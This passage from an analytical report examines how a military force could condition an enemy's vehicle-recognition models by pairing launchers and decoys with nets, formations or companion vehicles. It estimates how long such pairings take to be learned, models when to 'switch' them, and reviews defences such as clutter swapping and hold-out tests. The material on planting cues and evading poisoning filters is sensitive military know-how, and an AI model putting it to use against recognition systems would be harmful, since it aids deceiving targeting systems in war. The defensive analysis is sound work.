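| Missiles | 43.6 | 79.1 |
| Launcher vehicles | 28.1 | 28.8 |
| Groups of launcher vehicles | 47.3 | 51.6 |

Cannaday and colleagues suggest that the retraining in effect taught the detectors to ignore the pad. If so, the missile detector had been useful largely because it responded to pads, while the launcher detector recognised the vehicle. But the missile detector's new counterexamples also included launcher vehicles. It may have become less useful because it stopped mistaking launchers for missiles, since those mistakes would also have pointed to real sites. Retraining lowered both detectors' scores in ordinary tests by only about one point, so those tests did not reveal this difference between them.

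A site search could therefore raise an alarm over empty pads, or miss a launcher parked in a wood, even if nobody had planted a cue. A detector that looks for launcher vehicles could still find the launcher in the wood, and the small change in its ranking suggests that it would not need the pad.

### Skis without skiers

For companion vehicles, the closest evidence comes from everyday photographs of objects that usually appear together. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used COCO-Stuff, a collection in which skis appear with a person in 2,209 pictures and without one in only 29. They looked for the objects whose recognition depended most on a companion, using this ratio:

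bias(b, z) = average confidence in b when z is present / average confidence in b when z is absent

Here b is the object and z is its possible companion. For the 20 most affected kinds of object, a standard network's mean average precision, which is higher when pictures with the object rank above pictures without it, was 66.2 when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), an attempt to reproduce the study, found similar gaps for attributes of animals. Average precision for the attribute "hunter" was 34.8 when the animal was also "big" and 3.4 when it was not, close to the original study's 32.9 and 4.1.

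The gap reflects more than dependence on the companion. The researchers had selected the worst cases, and objects without their companions appeared from more varied angles. Average precision also tends to be lower when the pictures sought are rare. In a further test, Singh and colleagues deleted every training picture in which one of these objects appeared with its companion, so the network could no longer learn that link. It still scored only 28.4 on objects without companions, perhaps because so few examples remained. Similarly, if an enemy had few pictures of launchers on their own, its model could miss a lone launcher either because it had learned to rely on the truck as a cue or because it had too few examples of launchers alone.

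The link between two objects also works differently in each direction. Suppose a truck stands beside a share a of launchers and a share b of other vehicles. In the log-odds calculation for an ideal learner, the truck contributes:

- ln(a / b) when it is present
- ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)) when it is absent

If trucks accompany 99% of launchers but also half of all other vehicles, a truck's presence adds only 0.68 in favour of "launcher", while its absence subtracts 3.91. Moving a common companion away could therefore help hide a launcher, but placing one beside a decoy would do little to make the decoy look real. If trucks accompany only 1% of other vehicles, the weights are 4.60 and −4.60, so presence and absence are equally informative. Fuel trucks are probably closer to the first case because they serve many kinds of unit.

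Singh and colleagues studied classifiers that learn from a list of the objects in each picture, without their locations. Boxes around vehicles should help a detector separate a launcher from the truck beside it.

Detectors can learn relations between objects. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that uses the relative position of two objects as its cue, such as a person under an umbrella. The researchers falsified the labels on about 1.5% of the photographs and left the images unaltered. The attack could make the detector misclassify the person or miss them entirely. It succeeded more than 95% of the time in nine videos of real scenes, filmed in varied light and from different angles and distances.

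The experiment used photographs of ordinary scenes, as a planted pairing would, and the cue still worked after changes that often defeat colours and small patterns. A model could therefore also learn a launcher's position relative to its support vehicles. But the labels were false, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well an honestly labelled formation would work. Even this attack stopped being effective when less than about 0.9% of the pictures were falsified.

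### When detectors do not learn the lesson

Both detectors in *CIS-BA* belong to the YOLO family, and other designs can be much harder to mislead. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested several earlier attacks on four detectors, using a small blue square on the object as the trigger. They concluded that poisoned training data alone is an unreliable way to implant such behaviour.

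In one test, researchers trained detectors to overlook traffic signs marked with a square by removing the boxes around those signs from the training data. When the square was in the same position as in training, DINO, a transformer detector, missed 94% of marked signs, compared with 65% for YOLOv5, 59% for FCOS and 4% for Faster R-CNN. When the square's position was random in both training and testing, YOLOv5 missed 17%. Faster R-CNN missed fewer than 1% of real signs photographed with a physical marker.

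Attacks meant to change an object's class often left the true class in place as well. In everyday photographs, the three detectors tested gave more than 99% of marked objects the false class, but they also kept a box with the true class on 45% to 76% of them. Adding more poisoned pictures did not fully solve this for FCOS or Faster R-CNN. The attack worked much better on two of the detectors when the pictures were of traffic signs and the square was in a fixed position. YOLOv5 gave 97% of marked signs the false class and kept the true class on only 3%, while DINO did so on 94% and 6%.

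After a switch, a detector might therefore put two boxes on a bare launcher, one marked "decoy" and the other "launcher". An operator who saw both would know that something was wrong. Drawing fire to a decoy may be easier than hiding a launcher, because a single false box can draw fire, while hiding a launcher requires every correct box to disappear.

One attack that Dunnett and colleagues tested, which others had invented, used correct labels. It placed marks in the background of training pictures, away from any object, so that the detector would associate the marks with empty ground. This resembles the case in which the enemy keeps pictures of decoys in the open but draws no boxes around them. When the marks were later added to objects, the detectors missed 32% to 38% of the objects. They missed 55% to 80% when Dunnett and colleagues had varied the size of the marks in training. These figures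 include any objects that the detectors would have missed anyway.

These tests may underestimate how well covers work as cues, because the blue square was never more than 24 pixels wide, while a net can cover a whole vehicle. They may also overestimate how well companion vehicles work, since most of the attacks relied on false or missing labels. Dunnett and colleagues achieved consistent results on most of the detectors with their own method, but it changes the training procedure, which an observed force cannot do.

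### How the four kinds of cue compare

A cue also has to stay consistent while the enemy collects its pictures. Crews can take a net with them, but they have to remove it to drive or fire, and a drone may photograph the launcher then. Companion trucks break down, leave to fetch fuel or go to another unit, and the law limits the use of civilian vehicles in this role. A permanent missile site keeps its layout for years, but a force cannot rearrange it quickly, and the launchers spend time elsewhere. A force can choose the ground where it parks, but weather and seasons change how that ground looks.

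The table compares the ground, discussed earlier, with the other three kinds of cue. "Measured" refers to experiments on recognition models, none of which involved a cue planted by an army.

| Cue | Visible to which models | Survival across sensors | Keeping it consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Classifiers, including those with fairly tight crops (measured); detectors (inferred) | Cameras and radar (measured separately); thermal (inferred) | Moderately hard, because of weather and seasons (inferred) |
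| Cover | Nearly all models (inferred) | Varies with material; colour is lost in thermal and radar images (inferred) | Moderately hard, because crews remove it to move or fire (inferred) |
| Formation | Site searches, though the role of the exact layout is untested (measured in part); not tight crops (inferred) | Survives loss of colour (measured); radar (inferred) | Easy at permanent sites but slow to switch; hard for mobile units (inferred) |
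| Companion vehicle | Whole-image classifiers (measured with everyday objects); detectors (measured with false labels) | Probably visible in all three (inferred) | Hard, because vehicles have other work to do (inferred) |

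## How long must the pairing be kept up?

No published study appears to measure how long a force would have to keep up a pairing before an enemy's model learned it. In *Bait and Switch*, the simulated billboards were in place for one round of training, which did not represent any set number of days or months. An estimate depends on four things: the enemy's stock of older images, the length of its retraining window, the delay between taking a picture and fielding a model trained on it, and how strictly the force's own units obey orders. Depending on these, the model might learn the pairing in as little as about a month, or never. The force controls only the last of the four and would have to guess the others.

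### A toy model of accumulation

Every number in this model is invented. The enemy holds 20,000 older images, half of launchers and half of decoys, all correctly labelled. The cue points to the correct class in 50% of them, so at the start it doesn't help tell the two apart. The enemy gains 500 new images a week. The cue starts to outweigh the view of the vehicle when it points to the correct class in 80% of images, as it would for an ideal learner whose view of the vehicle is right 80% of the time.

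If the enemy trains on everything it has, the agreement rate after t weeks of perfect pairing is:

A(t) = (10,000 + 500t) / (20,000 + 500t)

This reaches 80% after 60 weeks, when the cue is right in 40,000 of 50,000 images. If the enemy trains only on the latest 26 weeks, its window always holds 13,000 images, and each week 500 paired images push out 500 old ones:

A(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × t/26

The cue then dominates after about 16 weeks, and the agreement rate reaches 100% after 26 weeks. If the enemy keeps all its training data, the rate never reaches 100%, and five years of perfect pairing would bring it to only 93%.

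Units will not obey perfectly. Crews take nets off to fire, and somebody will park a decoy under one. Suppose 10% of the new images are unpaired and the cue happens to be right in half of those, so that it is right in 95% of the new images overall. The wait grows to 80 weeks if the enemy keeps everything, but only to about 17 weeks with the 26-week window. More disobedience widens the difference:

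| New images that are unpaired | Agreement in new images | Weeks to 80%, all images kept | Weeks to 80%, latest 26 weeks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60 | about 16 |
| 10% | 95% | 80 | about 17 |
| 20% | 90% | 120 | about 20 |
| 30% | 85% | 240 | about 22 |
| 40% | 80% | never | 26 |

Labelling errors, such as decoys marked as launchers, have the same effect as disobedience.

The 80% threshold is the least certain part of the model. If the network has a sharper view of the vehicle that is right 95% of the time, the cue needs 23 weeks to outweigh it with the 26-week window, and 360 weeks, almost seven years, if the enemy keeps all its data. Real networks may also respond less at 80% than the threshold suggests, since Truong and Truong's coloured borders did little harm at that rate, though cues that are very easy to extract can outweigh the view of the vehicle sooner. A force that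 wanted a large effect would probably have to aim well above 80%, which it could reach in a reasonable time only if the enemy's retraining window were short.

### New vehicles and new nets

The long waits come from old images, and the enemy has none of a vehicle that has just entered service. If the force pairs the vehicle from its first day in the open, agreement is 100% from the first image, and the only unknown is how many images the model needs.

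When a force adds a new cue to an old vehicle, the cue's presence becomes strong evidence much sooner than its absence does. Suppose the force puts a net on every launcher and no decoy, and the net's pattern appears in none of the 20,000 older images. After one week the enemy has 250 pictures of netted launchers and none of anything else under that net, so an ideal learner quickly comes to treat the net as strong evidence of a launcher. The lack of a net is still weak evidence against a launcher, because the archive holds 10,000 launchers without one. If a is the share of launcher images that show the net, the net's absence adds ln(1 − a) to the log-odds of a launcher. This share has to reach 75% for a missing net to outweigh a view of the vehicle that is right 80% of the time, which takes 120 weeks if the enemy keeps all its images and about 20 weeks with the 26-week window.

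The two halves of the plan would therefore take effect at different speeds. A model might start mistaking a netted decoy for a launcher within weeks, but still find a bare launcher easily two years later.

### Real archives and real delays

If the enemy keeps every image and the pairing is perfect, the wait in weeks is 1.5 times the number of old images divided by the weekly intake. In the toy model, the old images equal 40 weeks of intake, so the wait is 60 weeks.

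Real archives are much larger. Ukraine's Avengers collection holds 5 million frames, and according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*, the defence ministry said that AI tools helped it spot 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. If each of those added one labelled frame, the stock would equal 417 weeks of intake and the cue would need about 12 years to win. This estimate is crude, because the frames cover many classes and one sighting can yield many frames, but it shows roughly how much a large archive slows the process. Forces News put Ukraine's drone footage for 2024 alone at 228 years of video, so there is plenty of material for such archives. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence added more than 500,000 hours of combat footage to its training library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage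 Are Now Training the Next Generation*. A model trained on such a library would learn a recent pairing slowly, if at all.

However, engineers have reasons not to use all of it. Equipment, cameras and seasons change, and a three-year-old picture of a tank without a cage may be a poor guide to what tanks look like today. Neither Ukraine nor the United States seems to have published how far back its retraining data goes.

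The delay before fielding adds to the wait. Suppose labelling, training and distribution take four weeks, and engineers start a new version every eight weeks. In the 26-week case, the cue becomes dominant in the data after about 16 weeks, but the first version to learn it reaches the field between weeks 20 and 28. Public figures for this delay are scarce. A few days has been reported for the US Navy's underwater target recognition, and one company claims hours for models on ships. No comparable Ukrainian figure seems to be public. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage, but he declined to give details.

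Frequent retraining makes a model learn a new pairing quickly only if old pictures also drop out of the training data. A model retrained every night on ten years of pictures would be up to date but would still learn the pairing very slowly.

### After the switch

Suppose the force has kept up perfect pairing for a full 26-week window, so the cue is right in every image the enemy trains on. If the force then stops pairing, and the cue is right in half of the new images, agreement falls below 80% after about ten weeks. If the force instead reverses the pairing, so the cue is wrong in every new image, this takes about five weeks.

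The delay that slowed the planting now helps the force. With a four-week delay and a new version every eight weeks, a corrected model would arrive between 9 and 17 weeks after the reversal. With overnight updates, it would arrive in just over five weeks.

If the enemy keeps all its images, the force must keep up the pairing for a very long time to gain a long-lasting advantage. After 60 weeks of pairing, agreement is exactly 80%, and the first contrary images push it below that level. After two years, agreement is 86%, and it takes 11 weeks of reversed pairing, or 29 weeks with no pairing, to bring it back down to 80%.

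These figures assume that the enemy labels the new images and trains on them, which is not certain. If labellers mostly see what the model has flagged, they may never see a launcher it missed, and the model's worst errors would then produce no training data. A strike on a decoy leaves wreckage that a drone can film, so strikes on decoys should lead to corrections sooner than missed launchers do, unless the launchers fire and reveal their positions.

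An enemy that suspects something would also retrain early. One week after a complete reversal, the window holds 12,500 misleading images and 500 contrary ones. Counting each contrary image seven times in training is enough to lower agreement to 78%. Five weeks is therefore closer to an upper limit for the data than to a forecast, at least against an enemy that has noticed its mistakes and can find the images that show them.

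### How retrained networks forget

The toy model assumes that engineers train each version from scratch, but they often fine-tune an existing network instead. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had taken publicly available models and retrained them on its own frontline data. If each update also starts from the previous version, images that left the window long ago still affect the network.

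How long such memories last is a central question in continual learning, the study of networks that keep learning from new data. Its best-known result is catastrophic forgetting: a network trained only on new material can quickly lose earlier skills, because it uses the same weights for old and new tasks. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing stored older examples into the new training data.

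Forgetting a cue is a narrower matter than forgetting a skill, and the training push explains much of it. In the simplest case, a network with one adjustable weight for the cue, each new image that contains the cue lowers that weight on average in proportion to:

c − a

Here c is the network's confidence in the cue and a is the agreement rate in the new images. A network that is 95% confident gets a downward push of 0.45 per image if the cue has become random, and 0.95 if the force has reversed it. With small training steps, its confidence takes about 2.3 times as long to fall from 95% to 80% when the cue is random as when it is reversed. If the new images do not contain the cue at all, the push is zero and the network does not forget the cue.

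This fits two earlier results. Further training on images without the planted speckle hardly weakened the speckle's link to the class, while further training on images in which a texture predicted the label could quickly make a network use a texture it had learned not to rely on. New images change how a network uses a cue when they contradict what it has learned about that cue. Thousands of pictures of artillery from another part of the front would therefore do little to correct a model that associates launchers with nets.

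Replaying stored images alongside new ones slows the repair. If the stored images all come from the paired period, the new ones must make up more than 20% of the mix to bring agreement below 80% when the pairing is fully reversed, and more than 40% when it has merely stopped. Engineers who replay nine old images for every new one, perhaps to protect the model's performance on other vehicles, would unintentionally preserve the shortcut.

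By the same reasoning, the shortest plausible time for planting is about a month. If engineers fine-tuned each version only on the latest four weeks of images, a month of strict pairing would fill the whole training set. Whether one such update would be enough depends on how well the network already recognised the vehicle.

A forgotten cue may also leave traces. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, networks that eventually learned the true rule still kept the cue. If a force resumed an old pairing, the enemy's model might relearn it faster than the first time, but nobody seems to have tested this with vehicles.

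### Striped trucks in Russian-held Ukraine

In late May 2026, pictures on social media showed Russian military trucks with bold white patterns painted over their green. The paint was apparently meant to confuse the AI-assisted drones that Ukraine was using to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels.

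Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that he expected each pattern to work for only a short time. A person can easily recognize a painted truck, but the model has to be retrained on thousands of images of them. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the model has to be retrained again.

At the toy model's rate of 500 images a week, collecting his "thousands of images" of striped trucks would take four weeks for 2,000 pictures and ten weeks for 5,000. Painting a few trucks takes days, so the painters would stay ahead on these numbers, though the numbers are chosen in their favour. Developers can also train on artificial images, as Newdick points out, and adding stripes to existing pictures of trucks is not hard. But Newdick thinks it is unclear how a model could cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

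It is hard to tell from public reports how the cycle has gone. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might have replaced the stripes, but Newdick showed both on 1 June, within days of the first pictures, so two units may simply have painted their trucks differently. In July, Humphreys still thought that zebra-striped trucks were unlikely to appear in training data, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). His general expectation does not establish what Ukraine's engineers had collected by then. None of these reports gives a detection rate for painted trucks.

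The stripes were meant to evade existing models, so they needed no preparation and should have worked on the first day, if they worked at all. A planted cue is meant to mislead future models, so it becomes useful only after the enemy has retrained.

Retraining could still turn the stripes into a cue, as it could the tyres on the bombers. Newdick notes that a drone could learn to hunt for the patterns because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia could then paint stripes on decoy trucks to draw fire. Repainting the real trucks green would help less, since Ukraine's archive is full of green trucks. As with the new net, the pairing would draw fire to decoys before it helped hide real targets.

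### Choosing the moment

A force with a working planted cue can probably use it only once or a few times, so it has to choose when. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) examines this problem for cracked codes, double agents, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedure. A switch is an example of the last. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, but saving it means missing opportunities.

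Axelrod, a political scientist, illustrated the choice with a die whose roll stands for the stakes of the current event. The results he gives fit a game in which a player who uses the resource wins twice the roll in dollars, while a player who waits pays the roll and tries again. Using it on the first roll earns $7 on average. For a player who waits for a three or more, the expected value V satisfies:

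V = (4/6) × 9 + (2/6) × (V − 1.5)

Four of the six rolls are high enough and pay $9 on average. The other two cost $1.50 on average and leave the player where he started. The expected gain is $8.25, the best available. Waiting for a four or more gives $8 on average, and waiting for a five or more gives $6. A player who holds out for a six loses $3 on average because the payments for waiting exceed the prize.

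Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret flaws in an opponent's software. They added two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource still works in the next period if its owner uses it now, and persistence, P, is the chance that it still works if the owner does not. The owner sets a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If p is the chance of that happening in a given period, G the average gain when it does, and w a discount for gains that come a period later, the value of the resource is:

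V = p × (G + wSV) + (1 − p) × wPV

The first term covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, collects G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods of waiting. Solving for V gives:

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

The owner works out V for each possible threshold and picks the one that gives the highest V. High persistence favours waiting, and so does low stealth, because a resource that will not survive its use should be saved for something important.

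For a planted cue, take a period of three months. In the toy model with a 26-week window, a reversal costs the cue its majority in about five weeks, so S is close to zero. With S = 0, a discount of 0.9 per period, and stakes that are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, the formula gives:

| Persistence (P) | Best threshold | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (use at once) | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.60 |
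| 0.8 | 3 | 3.95 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.20 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4.58 |

The stakes in war are seldom so even. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P at 0.8, the best policy is to wait until the stakes are 16 or 32. A force in this position would save its switch for a major offensive.

The 2014 formula fits imperfectly, mainly because a pairing needs upkeep. A flaw in someone else's software takes no effort to leave alone, but crews have to keep hauling nets and parking where they are told, and the force gives up other advantages in the meantime. If each period of waiting subtracts 1 on the same scale, the best threshold at P = 0.8 drops from 3 to 2. Upkeep is therefore a reason to switch earlier than the formula indicates. Early on, however, the cue is still getting stronger, which is a reason to wait that the formula also omits.

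Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the owner can estimate S and P. Some data exist for software. Attacks through unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and over three years other people independently found only about 3% to 5% of the flaws discovered in two popular browsers. No such figures exist for planted cues, and a force cannot inspect the enemy's model to check whether it has learned the cue or already lost it in retraining. The force might therefore wait for the great offensive and then switch a cue that had stopped working months before.

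In Axelrod's analysis, the stakes depend on whether the resource is relevant to the event, so a cue tied to missile launchers would be worth little in an operation that hardly used them. Important events are also rare in a long peace, and the resource may be lost before one comes. A pairing kept up through years of peace would have to outlast several generations of cameras and models. Axelrod credits William Harris with observing that this risk gives the owner a reason to use the resource in peacetime, for example to influence what the other side invests in.

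Axelrod also argued that better means of observation may increase the potential for deception. In the toy model this holds for an enemy that keeps all its images. If it doubled its intake to 1,000 images a week, it would absorb a perfect pairing in 30 weeks instead of 60.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Armies have conditioned human observers in this way, and the best-known case is Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973. Israel constantly watched the Egyptian side from aircraft and from towers along the canal, and Egypt knew it. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) reports that the Egyptian army held exercises near the canal from May to August. Israel prepared for battle each time, but gradually lowered its guard when nothing followed. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* says the manoeuvres were meant to put the Israeli army on alert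 repeatedly until it got used to them, and to test how fast it responded.

In 1973, the cue was the sight of Egyptian troops moving up to the Suez Canal, and the label was what happened next. Egypt did not have to falsify anything, because the earlier exercises were real. It then attacked from a build-up that looked like the earlier ones. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* recounts that Israeli intelligence mistook the concentration of troops at the start of October for annual exercises.

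People can learn such a lesson from very few examples. A perfect learner with no prior opinion who had seen, say, five exercises end harmlessly would put the chance of a harmless sixth at 6/7, or 86%. Israeli analysts already believed that Egypt was unlikely to start a war, and the Cairo Review dates this belief to August 1970 at the latest, well before these exercises. Each alert also took money and effort, which gave Israel's leaders a motive to stop reacting that a neural network does not have.

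That makes it hard to say how much the exercises themselves achieved. Mansour's *Strategic deception in the October War* (2023) traces the deception plan back to May 1971 and mostly covers political signals, such as the expulsion of about 20,000 Soviet experts and the announcement that Princess Margaret would visit Cairo on 7 October. Mansour also writes that President Sadat's threats of war in 1971 and 1972 were aimed mainly at a domestic audience, which would mean that some of the conditioning was accidental.

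Egypt also had to reinforce the conditioning near the end. When Egypt called up reservists for the September exercise, Israel again feared war, according to The Week. To ease that fear, Egypt began sending reservists home on 4 October and gave soldiers leave to go on pilgrimage, knowing that Israel was monitoring the pilgrims. A fielded model won't reassess its output because of a detail it was never trained to notice, but the analysts who use it might.

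Israel also unlearned the pairing faster than a retrained network would. It learned in one afternoon that an Egyptian exercise could be the start of a war, while the model in the toy example needs five weeks of pictures that contradict the pairing, and longer if nobody labels them.

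## How can the side training the model find and remove planted cues?

Engineers are more likely to find a planted cue by changing the scene around a vehicle and checking whether the model's prediction changes than by searching their data for tampered images. Most filters for poisoned data flag images that differ from the rest. An image with a planted cue may not stand out, because it is a genuine photograph, its label may be correct, and most other images of the same class may share the cue.

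### Why filters for poisoned data may miss the cue

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can separate a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. To demonstrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

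A strict pairing, such as every launcher standing under a net, violates most of the assumptions behind existing defences. Many defences assume that tampered images form a separate cluster in the network's internal descriptions, but if every launcher is under a net, there are no launchers without nets to form a second cluster. If 5% of launchers stand in the open, they form the small cluster, and a filter that deleted it would make the pairing perfect by removing the images that best protect the model. A defence that assumes a small trigger would overlook a net that covers a whole vehicle. Defences with mathematical guarantees protect against only a limited number of altered images, and a pairing could involve far more.

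Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images contain it. The method estimates g(k) by training many networks on random parts of the data, then deletes the images that contain the strongest feature. Under a strict pairing, the same images contain both the net and the launcher, so the method could not tell the two features apart, and deleting those images would delete the whole class.

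AutoDetect, the filter that Liezenga and colleagues built for military imagery, flags patches that look out of place. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. For each new image, AutoDetect averages the rebuilding error within each 25-by-25-pixel window and takes the highest average. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared with the window errors in a set of clean images.

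The researchers tested AutoDetect on the held-out part of a collection of 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly taken from the ground. Each test picture appeared once unaltered and once with a slightly transparent patch, 25 pixels wide in a 320-pixel frame. AutoDetect's AUROC was 0.941, meaning a patched picture had a higher error score than a clean one about 94% of the time. The best other method they ran on these pictures reached 0.902. AutoDetect did slightly better on everyday photographs (0.965 and 0.970), but with patches only 10 pixels wide it fell to 0.503, which is no better than guessing.

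A net would probably not stand out in this way, because the clean reference images have to come from the same kind of data and, under a strict pairing, would contain the same nets. Liezenga and colleagues do not expect AutoDetect to do well against poisoning without patches. The attack in their study was also weak. When they poisoned 30% of the training images, it succeeded in at most 39.4% of cases, and they suspect that the false labels did more damage than the patch. They note that a manual check could find such labels, but it would find nothing wrong with a correctly labelled pairing.

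The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends research on adversaries who use camouflage, concealment and denial to influence a model's training without breaching any computers. It adds that nobody can test for every possible trigger and that defences designed for known attacks do not work against novel ones, and therefore recommends using red teams, whose members play the enemy, to look for weaknesses. A red team could plant a cue in its own side's training images and see whether the engineers notice.

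### Tests that change the picture

The simplest test is to blank out the vehicle or the background, as Shaya did with radar images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, he recommends reporting both results beside every accuracy figure, since they require only two extra training runs. The background-only test works even if the cue is paired with the target in every available image, because a network given only the cue should be right about as often as the cue correctly predicts the target. But a high score does not show whether the enemy arranged the link or launchers tend to stand in such places anyway.

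This test can't detect a planted cue that covers the vehicle, such as a net. The net lies within the vehicle's outline, so the square that hides the launcher hides the net too. The background-only network could then score no better than chance even though the ordinary model still relied on the net. Engineers would have to suspect the nets first, then blank them out or repaint them separately.

Pasting vehicles into other scenes tests the finished model more directly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this with everyday objects in nine broad classes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network trained on ordinary pictures recognised 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% in randomly chosen scenes.

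The effect was much larger on radar images. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, replaced the clutter around MSTAR vehicles with real clutter from elsewhere. Six networks that had scored 96% to 98% lost 48 to 73 percentage points. The size of the drop also depends on what replaces the clutter. One network lost 28 points with random noise, 48 with real clutter and 56 with a blank background, so testing with noise alone would have greatly understated its reliance on the clutter.

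Engineers can run this test without naturally unpaired images because they make their own. Covers are again a problem, because software can replace a netted launcher with a bare one only by inventing whatever the net hides.

Engineers can sometimes remove a cue just by processing the same images differently. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, noticed that in the display copies of some MSTAR images, one vehicle type had a much brighter background than another. A network trained on these copies scored 97.2%, but its accuracy fell to 65.3% on new test images made from the raw data with the contrast evened out. Training on evened-out images as well raised it to 88.5%, which is probably a fairer measure of how well the network recognised the vehicles.

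### Holding out places, units and periods

Randomly chosen test images contain the same cue as the training images, so engineers need to hold out larger blocks of images. Holding out every image from certain locations can expose a cue tied to particular ground, as it did with ATRNet-STAR, but it will not expose a net that the force uses everywhere.

Holding out a unit works if different units behave differently. No public test does this with real military units, but Dong and colleagues held out individual tanks. They trained a network on one T-72 and three other types of vehicle, then tested it on five T-72s that were not in the training data. It recognised 90.9% of the images overall, and from 79.7% to 95.6% for individual tanks. The tanks also differed in configuration, so background explains at most part of the range.

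The best test for a pairing that began recently is probably to train on images from after it began and test on older ones. Suppose the vehicle's appearance identifies it correctly 80% of the time, while the cue did so in half of last year's images and 95% of this year's. An ideal learner trained on last year's images ignores the cue and scores 80% on this year's, so the test doesn't reveal the cue. If it trains on this year's images instead, it follows the cue and scores 95% on that year's images but only 50% on last year's. Engineers who train on a short retraining window should therefore keep the older images for testing.

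All these hold-outs fail if the enemy has shown the vehicle only with its net since its first day in the open. The archive then has no images of the vehicle without the net to test on, and a model that recognises only the net would pass every time.

### Changing the background during training

Training on the vehicle alone removes most cues outside its outline. Shaya recounts that Heiligers and Huizing reported radar network scores of 97.6% for whole images and 97.2% for images containing only the target. On new ground, Shaya's vehicle-only network scored 30.8%, close to the best published result for that kind of image (33.6%). However, engineers also need to outline each vehicle when they use the model, and Peng and colleagues consider precise outlines unlikely to be available before anyone has identified the target.

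Clutter swapping avoids this problem by changing only the training images. Geng and colleagues cut 1,159 pieces of scenery, including buildings, trees, roads and grass, from the wider MSTAR collection. They divided 175 of these into separate pools for training and testing, then replaced the background in each vehicle image, pixel by pixel, with a random piece. Networks trained on the original images did noticeably worse when the test backgrounds changed, but networks trained on varied backgrounds performed well. If engineers choose the scenery without regard to class, the old background no longer helps predict the label, no matter how strictly the two were paired.

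Contrastive feature alignment, the method that Peng and colleagues developed, goes a step further. For each training image, they make a copy with the vehicle and its shadow intact and the clutter replaced by noise or a blank. The network processes both, and training makes this total small:

total = ½ × [ℓ(original) + ℓ(copy)] + λ × D

The two ℓ terms are the usual penalties for wrong answers. D is the difference between the network's internal representations of the two images, with extra weight on the parts that changed most, and λ sets how much this difference counts. To lower D, the network has to represent the vehicle the same way whatever surrounds it.

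With this training, the six networks lost at most 4.8 points of accuracy when real clutter from elsewhere surrounded the vehicle, although they had trained only on noise and blanks. On the usual test images, their accuracy ranged from 0.1 points higher to 1.3 points lower than before. Most of the benefit seems to come from the altered copies, since D added only just over four points on swapped clutter. But three of the networks still lost 17 to 22 points when Peng and colleagues brightened the existing clutter.

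Causal regularisation is easier to apply, but the evidence for it is weaker. Dong and colleagues add a second network that weights each part of the first network's internal description. It should raise the weights of parts that describe the vehicle and lower the weights of parts that describe the background. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised the accuracy of two common networks from 92.8% to 98.6% and from 95.7% to 98.2%. On the unseen T-72s, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.0%.

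But the standard test images have the same kind of clutter as the training images, and Dong and colleagues did not test the method on swapped clutter. Their formula doesn't identify the background either. The second network learns from the same labels as the first, so if the presence of a net predicts those labels perfectly, training could raise the net's weight along with the launcher's.

### Rebalancing the examples

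If the cue points to the wrong label in some training images, engineers can make those images count for more. Suppose the cue is right in 950 images and wrong in 50. Counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times makes the two groups count equally, which lowers the cue's log-odds weight from 2.94 to zero.

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts these weights during training. Engineers first divide the images into groups by class and cue, such as netted launchers, bare launchers, netted decoys and bare decoys. Training then concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest average penalty. In *Just Train Twice*, engineers train one network, collect the training images it misclassifies, and give those images more weight when training a second. This method does not require them to sort the training images into groups.

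Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer can work about as well. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to choose a class. The researchers kept the earlier layers of an ordinary network and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which every group was equally common.

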